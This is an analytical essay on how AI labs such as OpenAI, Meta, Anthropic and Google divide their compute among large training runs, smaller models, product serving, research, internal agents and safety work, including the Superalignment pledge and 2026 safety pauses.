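A very large model may be able to do things that no number of smaller ones can. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for this using the company's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for loss. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a model at 0.76 gives it about 47%.

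Even a gain that small may bring new abilities. OpenAI had been setting its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts this account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

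Splitting a compute budget across several runs raises the loss only slightly. On the invented scaling curve used earlier for experiments, one run of 10^26 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.73, while ten runs of 10^25 FLOP each reach 1.78. If a valuable ability appears only below 1.75, only the large run will produce it. If abilities improve smoothly as loss falls, the lab gives up little by training ten smaller models instead.

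A lab can also build many products on one large pre-training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of a few base models, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5.

A large model can also be used to train smaller ones, and this takes the least extra compute while the large model is still in training. In distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns from both the actual next token and the probabilities that the larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. The teacher has to process the student's training text to produce those probabilities. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token, so processing 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.7×10^25 FLOP. Training Maverick, a Llama 4 model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, on the same text takes only 3.1×10^24 FLOP. Meta avoided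 most of the extra compute by using the probabilities that Behemoth produced during its own pre-training. It ran Behemoth separately only on text added for the student.

### The case for several smaller runs

Smaller runs give a lab results sooner. Suppose a cluster can do either one run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days or ten consecutive runs of 10^25 FLOP in ten days each. With ten runs, the lab can improve its training recipe nine times. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10%, the last model is as good as one trained with 2.4×10^25 FLOP on the original recipe, which is still well short of the large run. The improvements would have to average 29% for the last small model to match the large one. So faster feedback rarely justifies giving up the large run unless the lab also learns from customers or can use the better recipe in a later large run.

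Dividing the compute also limits the damage from a failed run. Suppose one lab uses all its compute on a single run, another divides the same amount among ten, and each run has a one-in-five chance of failing. Both labs waste a fifth of their compute on average, but the first has a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing to release, while the second will almost certainly have several usable models. This protection is weaker if all ten runs share faulty data or code.

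A smaller model is cheaper to serve, and serving capacity can determine whether a lab releases a large model widely. When Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026, it said the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI gave investors a different reason for the model's limited release, in a memo citing analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that Anthropic was short of compute. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that explanation, but both reasons could be true. Anthropic had recently suffered outages and had stopped supporting some outside agent software.

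Some products need a model of their own. OpenAI had to train Sora Turbo separately because a larger language model would not have generated video. It offered GPT-4o mini for customers who wanted low prices. OpenAI could have trained eight or nine models like GPT-4o for the price of GPT-4.5's final run.

Splitting the budget for final runs between products did little to limit the size of OpenAI's largest run in 2024. By the earlier calculation, all the other final runs together cost about $90 million, compared with $430 million for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had cancelled them all and spent the money on GPT-4.5, that run would have been about a fifth larger. Even if every other model was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the GPT-4.5 run would have been little more than twice as large, and OpenAI would have had no other new model to sell.

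### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while it was still training the model, and released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, the same day. Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters in total and uses 17 times as much compute per token as Maverick. Meta said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but claimed a leading position only among models that answer without extended reasoning.

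Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model, without a very large training run. It used 32,000 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens. With 288 billion parameters active per token, training on 30 trillion tokens takes 5.2×10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the estimate in *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, a forum post. This is about two and a half times GPT-4's compute and only 30% more than that of Meta's previous largest model, Llama 3 405B. At the speed Meta reported, the run would take 48 days and cost about $74 million at $2 per chip-hour. Patel and colleagues think Meta used three to four times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. That would raise the total to between 8×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, above Epoch's minimum of three times GPT-4's compute.

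Meta planned internally to release Behemoth in April 2025, then in June, and then in the autumn or later, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by RTÉ. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance on earlier models to justify a release. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) adds that Meta never publicly committed to a date.

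In July, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of disappointing internal results. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* says testing stopped when Meta set up its new Superintelligence Lab. *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) reports that senior members of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open models had not changed and that it had never released everything it developed. The researcher Glenn Lockwood concludes in *Llama 4* that Meta gave up on Behemoth before releasing it because it performed poorly.

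Patel and colleagues, who are outside analysts, believe several decisions about the model's design and data were to blame. Meta has not published its own explanation.

One problem was Meta's use of chunked attention, which saves memory by dividing a long text into fixed blocks. In most layers of the network, a token at the start of a block cannot draw on the text before it. This makes it hard for the model to follow its own reasoning past the end of a block. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed this.

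Another was the way Behemoth assigns tokens to its "experts", the parts of the network that specialise in different tokens. Meta began by letting each expert choose the tokens it would process. This spreads the work evenly and keeps chips busy in training, when an expert can choose from many thousands of tokens. But when the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time for each user, so the experts have very few to choose from. Meta switched partway through training to letting each token choose its experts, and Patel and colleagues believe the result was meaningfully worse than if Meta had used that method from the start.

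Meta also switched during the run from public web collections to text from its own crawler, which it had trouble cleaning and deduplicating. It adopted some design choices without proper ablations, and competing research groups had no leader to decide between them.

If this account is right, Behemoth is weak evidence about the returns to size, because similar mistakes would also have harmed a smaller model. But its size made the mistakes more expensive and slower to correct. Meta had to rebuild its reinforcement learning software for the two-trillion-parameter model and discard 95% of the instruction-tuning examples, compared with about half for smaller models. Some of the compute was still useful, because Meta used Behemoth to help train Maverick and Scout. Patel and colleagues say that Behemoth's flaws also limited those models, and that neither was the best of its size.

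### Limits on chips and data

Four explanations for the flagship's lag lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too few chips in one place | Runs grow in steps as larger sites open, and the labs with the largest sites make the largest runs |
| Shortage of data | Runs stop growing when suitable text runs out, at a similar size in every lab |
| Weak returns to larger pre-training | A larger run hardly lowers the loss, or lowers it without making the model more useful |
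| Allocation | Labs have enough chips for larger runs but use them for other work |

The largest training runs so far fit the idea that labs lacked big enough sites. Of the five labs that Epoch AI tracks, the former xAI had the smallest fleet at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Yet it had done the largest run Epoch knows of, for Grok 4, and it kept most of its chips at two data centres in Memphis. OpenAI's largest run so far also took place at a very large new site.

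Physical limits are also why nobody should have expected a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025. Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. To repeat that increase every two years, a lab would need ten times as much capacity each year, which You told Transformer was unrealistic. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that uses a constant share of capacity takes more than three years to grow a hundredfold.

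But a lack of large sites can't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already done the larger run. The Goodyear cluster could have done two to six times 6×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The explanation doesn't fit Meta either. The forum post on Llama 4 estimates that Meta should have had more than 100,000 H100s for training, three times as many as it used for Behemoth. At Behemoth's speed, 100,000 chips could have done a run more than six times as large as Behemoth's in 100 days.

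If the runs stayed small because those chips were busy with other work, the cause was how the labs allocated their chips rather than a shortage of them. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommendation systems for posts and advertisements in mid-2025. OpenAI also needed large clusters for experiments.

A shortage of text would probably not have stopped a run of GPT-4.5's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2.7×10^26 FLOP needs about 30 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta had collected for Llama 4 by April 2025, including images and video. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion.

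The data shortage limits a lab much more if it wants a model it can serve cheaply. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, each seen once, takes only 1.8×10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 used. To use the 6×10^26 FLOP that a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet allowed, the lab would need about 1,000 trillion tokens for a model of that size. It can repeat its text, generate synthetic data or do more reinforcement learning, but it can't make ordinary pre-training much larger without also making the model larger and more expensive to serve. Limited data and the cost of serving could together have kept many flagship models near GPT-4's compute, even though neither would have done so alone.

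Still, the evidence is against a fixed limit on the size of a training run. By Epoch's estimate, Grok 3 had already used 4.6×10^26 FLOP by early 2025, several times as much as most of its rivals. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra with even more compute, partly on data that earlier models had generated. If a shortage of text limited OpenAI in 2025, the company had found a way around it by 2026.

### Weak returns or other uses for the chips

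OpenAI's loss figures suggest that larger pre-training still worked. On thezvi's reading of the company's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being released almost three years apart. For most of that time, OpenAI's flagships used little more compute than GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, which used more compute and had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The large run therefore gave OpenAI a lower loss about a year before its later flagships matched it.

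The loss fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Some of the fall may have come from better methods that would also have helped small runs.

The measurements have flaws, though. GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer method produces 10% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict, so a loss of 0.91 on the new tokens corresponds to about 0.82 on the old ones. In that case, models made some progress after GPT-4 even though their measured losses appear flat. The change would not affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and later models if they all use the newer method.

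A more serious doubt is that models may have memorised some of the test data. Patel and colleagues report that during work on GPT-4.5, OpenAI discovered that parts of its internal code came from public sources, so what had looked like better understanding was partly memory. Larger models tend to memorise more, so this error would exaggerate the benefit of a large run. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff who call the same code their best test because they know it is "not out there". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI removed the copied parts before using the code for the published figures. According to thezvi, Toby Ord also suspects that the measurement method produced the chart's shape, but thezvi doubts this.

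The best argument for weak returns is that GPT-4.5 was not a successful product despite its lower loss. In comments to Transformer, You said he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and he called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reasoning training, so its weak results do not show what a model of that size could do with equally good post-training.

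The calculation of possible runs best fits the explanation that OpenAI chose to allocate its chips to other work. In early 2025, repeating GPT-4.5's run would have taken 14–18% of OpenAI's chips for about four months. OpenAI had the chips and the experience to do this, but it probably used a smaller run for GPT-5. The objection is that this describes the decision without explaining it. A lab's managers divide chips according to what they expect to gain, so serving costs, limited data and the success of reasoning training could all have led them to choose a smaller run.

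OpenAI may have used a larger share of its chips for Astra's run than for GPT-5's, which would suggest that it had come to see more value in a large run and was not merely enlarging its runs as its fleet grew. If GPT-5 used 6×10^25 FLOP, its run needed the equivalent of about 4% of OpenAI's early-2025 chips for 100 days. Astra's run used at least 7% of the fleet if the fleet had doubled since the end of 2025, and 15% if it had not grown. The share therefore rose if the two runs lasted about equally long. On the high estimate for GPT-5, 2.5×10^26 FLOP, its share was already 15–19%, so there was no rise.

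## How labs settle and revise the division

If OpenAI gave Astra's training run a larger share of its chips than it gave GPT-5's, it had to leave a smaller share for other work. Outsiders learn about such choices mostly from OpenAI's executives and its current and former staff, who often disagree.

### How OpenAI ranks its projects

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the procedure in a 2025 Core Memory podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki review a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen uses the allocation of compute to show the research organisation, then about 500 people, what the priorities are. An even split of the roughly $8.8 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025 would have given each project about $29 million. GPT-4.5's final run cost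 roughly 15 times that, so one flagship model can displace many ordinary projects.

Chen also said that more compute goes into exploration than into training "the actual artifact", meaning the model OpenAI releases. This supports Denain and Wu's finding that final runs take a minority of research compute, though "more" could mean anything over 50%.

By June 2026, OpenAI's leaders were directing more of the compute themselves. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said they give large blocks to three to five big bets in each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools to spend on ideas they believe in or to adjust the prescribed amounts. Chen named three broad areas: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment with post-training. If each is one organisation, OpenAI has between 9 and 15 big bets. He said the overall research plan stays stable, but leaders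 have to reconsider at each allocation round whether compute and people are assigned to the right things.

Central control can help an unpopular idea. Chen recalled that staff questioned the early work on reasoning models, because pre-training followed by post-training was already working well. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, were among those who pushed for it.

It can also leave ideas the leaders don't favour without enough compute. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten current and former employees, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Teams behind the Sora video and DALL-E image models felt neglected.

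Chen rejected this account, telling The Irish Times that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, the claim is hard to reconcile with the leaked accounts. Research took about 54% of compute spending in 2025, so more than nine-tenths of that research spending would have had to go to long-term work. He more likely meant a majority of research compute, or counted most work on language models as foundational. Either reading is compatible with the complaints, since OpenAI could spend heavily on long-term language-model research and still refuse most other requests.

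### When customers need more chips

Accounts differ on how easily labs can move research chips to serving. An unnamed reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk argued in a comment that top labs don't trade research compute against inference from day to day. According to the commenter, managers set each team's budget in advance, and the team queues enough experiments to keep its chips almost fully busy. This is weak evidence, but Fortune reported in its coverage of OpenAI's safety research that the company did have quarterly compute budgets in 2023 and 2024.

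OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a closer link. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* covers a video in which he said that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to launch features and invest in research. Both accounts could be right if team budgets usually hold until the next allocation round but managers have to reopen them when demand surges enough.

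When serving needs more chips, the effect on a flagship training run depends on which work managers protect. Suppose a lab has 50,000 chips for serving, 15,000 for a flagship run and 35,000 for other research. A popular launch then requires another 10,000 for serving. If managers protect the flagship run, other research loses 29% of its chips. If they cut the flagship run and other research by 20% each, the run keeps 12,000 chips and takes 125 days instead of 100.

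Most changes in the division happen without such a transfer, because the fleet keeps growing. If a lab goes from 100,000 chips to 400,000 and keeps 10,000 on its flagship run, the run's share falls from 10% to 2.5%. Nobody has to argue for a cut, so a lab that reviews only new requests when allocating compute could easily miss the decline.

A lab can also increase serving capacity without taking chips from research, by running more efficient software on the chips it already uses for serving. Brockman told Stratechery that when ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, OpenAI was running fairly inefficient inference software. Its research side had better versions, and a group of employees moved them into the product.

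By 2026, OpenAI was dropping whole products. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. He expected to have too little compute even for those. OpenAI had already shut down Sora, its video generator, and Brockman later told Stratechery that it did so because it was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to focus.

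Cancelling Sora probably freed little of the budget for final runs, since Sora Turbo's run had taken only about 4% of that budget in 2024. Any large saving would have come from no longer serving videos to users or running experiments on later video models.

Brockman's account is especially important because he now has wide control over such decisions. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that Brockman runs day-to-day operations while Altman remains chief executive. Brockman told Stratechery that people at OpenAI regularly debate whether ChatGPT's huge consumer audience distracted the company from business customers. He saw some truth on both sides.

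### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans, and publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20%.

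According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The table shows how much compute each possibility would provide, using Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, 103,000 H100-equivalents, as a stand-in for the compute that OpenAI had secured.

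| Meaning of the pledge | H100-equivalents for the team at first | Share of the end-of-2023 fleet | Share of the end-of-2024 fleet | Share of the end-of-2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% in every year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,030 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its fleet then grew many times over. Even on the most generous reading of the promise, the team would have had little more than 1% of the fleet by the end of 2025. If "secured" included chips on order, all these figures would be higher, but the team's share would still have fallen as OpenAI bought more.

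OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between the quarterly budget meetings. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

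Five of the sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. The sources agreed that the team got far less than 20%, which is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not provide that much in the first year. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would have looked the same until the company disbanded the team.

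Outsiders could check such a promise only if the lab published the total compute on which the share is based, the date of that total, the amount due each year and a definition of the work that counts. The definition matters because safety work overlaps with product development. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman emphasised rigorous testing of models under development. If OpenAI counted all such testing as safety research, it could report a much larger share without giving a separate safety team any more chips.

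### Anthropic's shared pool

Anthropic has disclosed less about how it divides its compute, which its prospectus describes as a "single, shared resource". Customers want more compute than the company has, so each chip it keeps for research costs it some revenue that it could earn immediately.

Managers of a shared pool have the authority to move chips between uses, but they can't always do so in practice. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. A team whose software runs well on TPUs may need time to adapt it for spare Nvidia chips.

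In the spring of 2026, Anthropic dealt with its compute shortage partly by renting more capacity. In *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, Parekh quotes press reports that the company agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Amodei said the rate of growth had overwhelmed Anthropic, and that he hoped the 80-fold pace would not continue.

### Inside Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

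A lab inside a large technology company also has to compete with the company's other businesses for compute. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rents chips to cloud customers and uses AI in search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI cites Alphabet's chief financial officer as saying that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half was expected to do so in 2026.

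The cloud half is not entirely lost to DeepMind, because it includes inference for business customers who use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

**DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%**

The true share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Moving another 5% of Google's compute to the cloud business would cut DeepMind's share by about one percentage point if DeepMind got its usual proportion of the added cloud capacity, or by about three if outside customers got all of it. Research could lose more than this, because any compute DeepMind keeps in the cloud half mainly serves customers.

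The outside customers include DeepMind's rivals. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, according to Tom's Hardware, an average of nearly $16 billion a year. That is close to the $16.76 billion that Alphabet spent in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research but also include some legal and administrative costs.

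An independent lab pays rent for its research chips, whereas Alphabet's main cost in using its own chips for research is the income it gives up by not renting them out. Epoch AI thinks these chips may cost Google less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour. If a cloud customer would pay $2, Alphabet gives up almost $900 million or more in profit by using 100,000 H100-equivalents for DeepMind's research for a year. It may still prefer the research, because a better Gemini model could earn more than renting out the chips would.

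Microsoft faces a similar choice between renting chips to outside labs and using them for its own products. It rents compute to OpenAI, and Anthropic has agreed to pay it at least $44.9 billion from November 2026 to May 2033, about $7 billion a year. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. It used to give OpenAI 20% of the revenue from that business, but Epoch AI reports that it stopped after the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft now keeps more of that revenue, so it has a stronger reason to use chips to serve its own customers instead of renting them out.

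At Meta, generative AI competes for compute mainly with the software that recommends posts and advertisements. Meta forecast in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business" and not to generative AI. The forecast doesn't show how Meta divided its AI chips, because capital spending also includes things unrelated to AI. For example, if generative AI took 45% of the total, that would be half of AI spending if 10% of the total was unrelated to AI, but 69% if 35% was.

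Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Superintelligence Labs received between 33% and 80% of the company's AI compute in 2025. Meta can't easily take compute from its recommendation systems, because they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nevertheless promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Outsiders can't check this promise, and Meta could meet it partly by keeping the lab small.

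### AI agents as internal users

Labs now also have to allocate compute to AI agents that work for their own staff. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic used its own models to estimate in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

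Neither figure is a share of compute. The compute used in an agent-workday could vary widely with the size of the model and how much text it processes. Suppose an agent-workday takes 100 million tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters. The 3,100 agent-workdays for every 1,000 employees would need about 3,600 H100s at 20% utilisation, which is 0.2% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. The real figure could be many times higher, particularly if agents use larger models or run overnight.

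The experiments that agents start may need more chips than the agents themselves. On these assumptions, one of the small ablations that Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3 takes about as much compute as running an agent for eleven workdays, so an agent that launches even one such test a day uses far more compute on the test than on its own inference.

This makes the allocation process more important. The commenter on ChinaTalk argued that because the chips are always busy, a new researcher speeds up a lab only if their ideas are better than the average idea already in the queue. Agents that mostly produce average ideas would likewise lengthen the queue without adding much progress. They could still help by finding faults before a run starts or by making the software more efficient, because either would let the same chips run more experiments.

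### The safety pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI changed its use of compute for safety reasons. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, it announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models.

In mid-August, Anthropic saw no need for a general pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But at the end of the month, it said it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks) for several weeks.

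It is not known how OpenAI used the freed capacity, which could have been large. If the paused work had occupied a cluster the size of Astra's (100,000 GB200s), two weeks would have freed about 85 million H100-hours, worth $170 million at $2 an hour. That is 40% of the chip-time that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5's final run. OpenAI could have used the chips for serving, for experiments outside the pause or for safety work, or left some idle. The September pause ruled out some of these uses, because many internal agents depend on tool-using inference.

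A pause delays a run but doesn't necessarily make it smaller. If a lab stops a 100-day run for two weeks and then finishes it, the model's training compute is unchanged, but some of it falls in a later quarter. An analyst who compares one quarter's spending with one release could mistake this delay for a change in priorities.

The new monitoring could have a more lasting effect. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects monitoring to add about 20% to compute use. If that increase applied to all research compute and the number of chips stayed the same, monitoring would take a sixth of research capacity, more than all of OpenAI's final runs took in 2024. It would take much less if OpenAI monitored only its most capable models.
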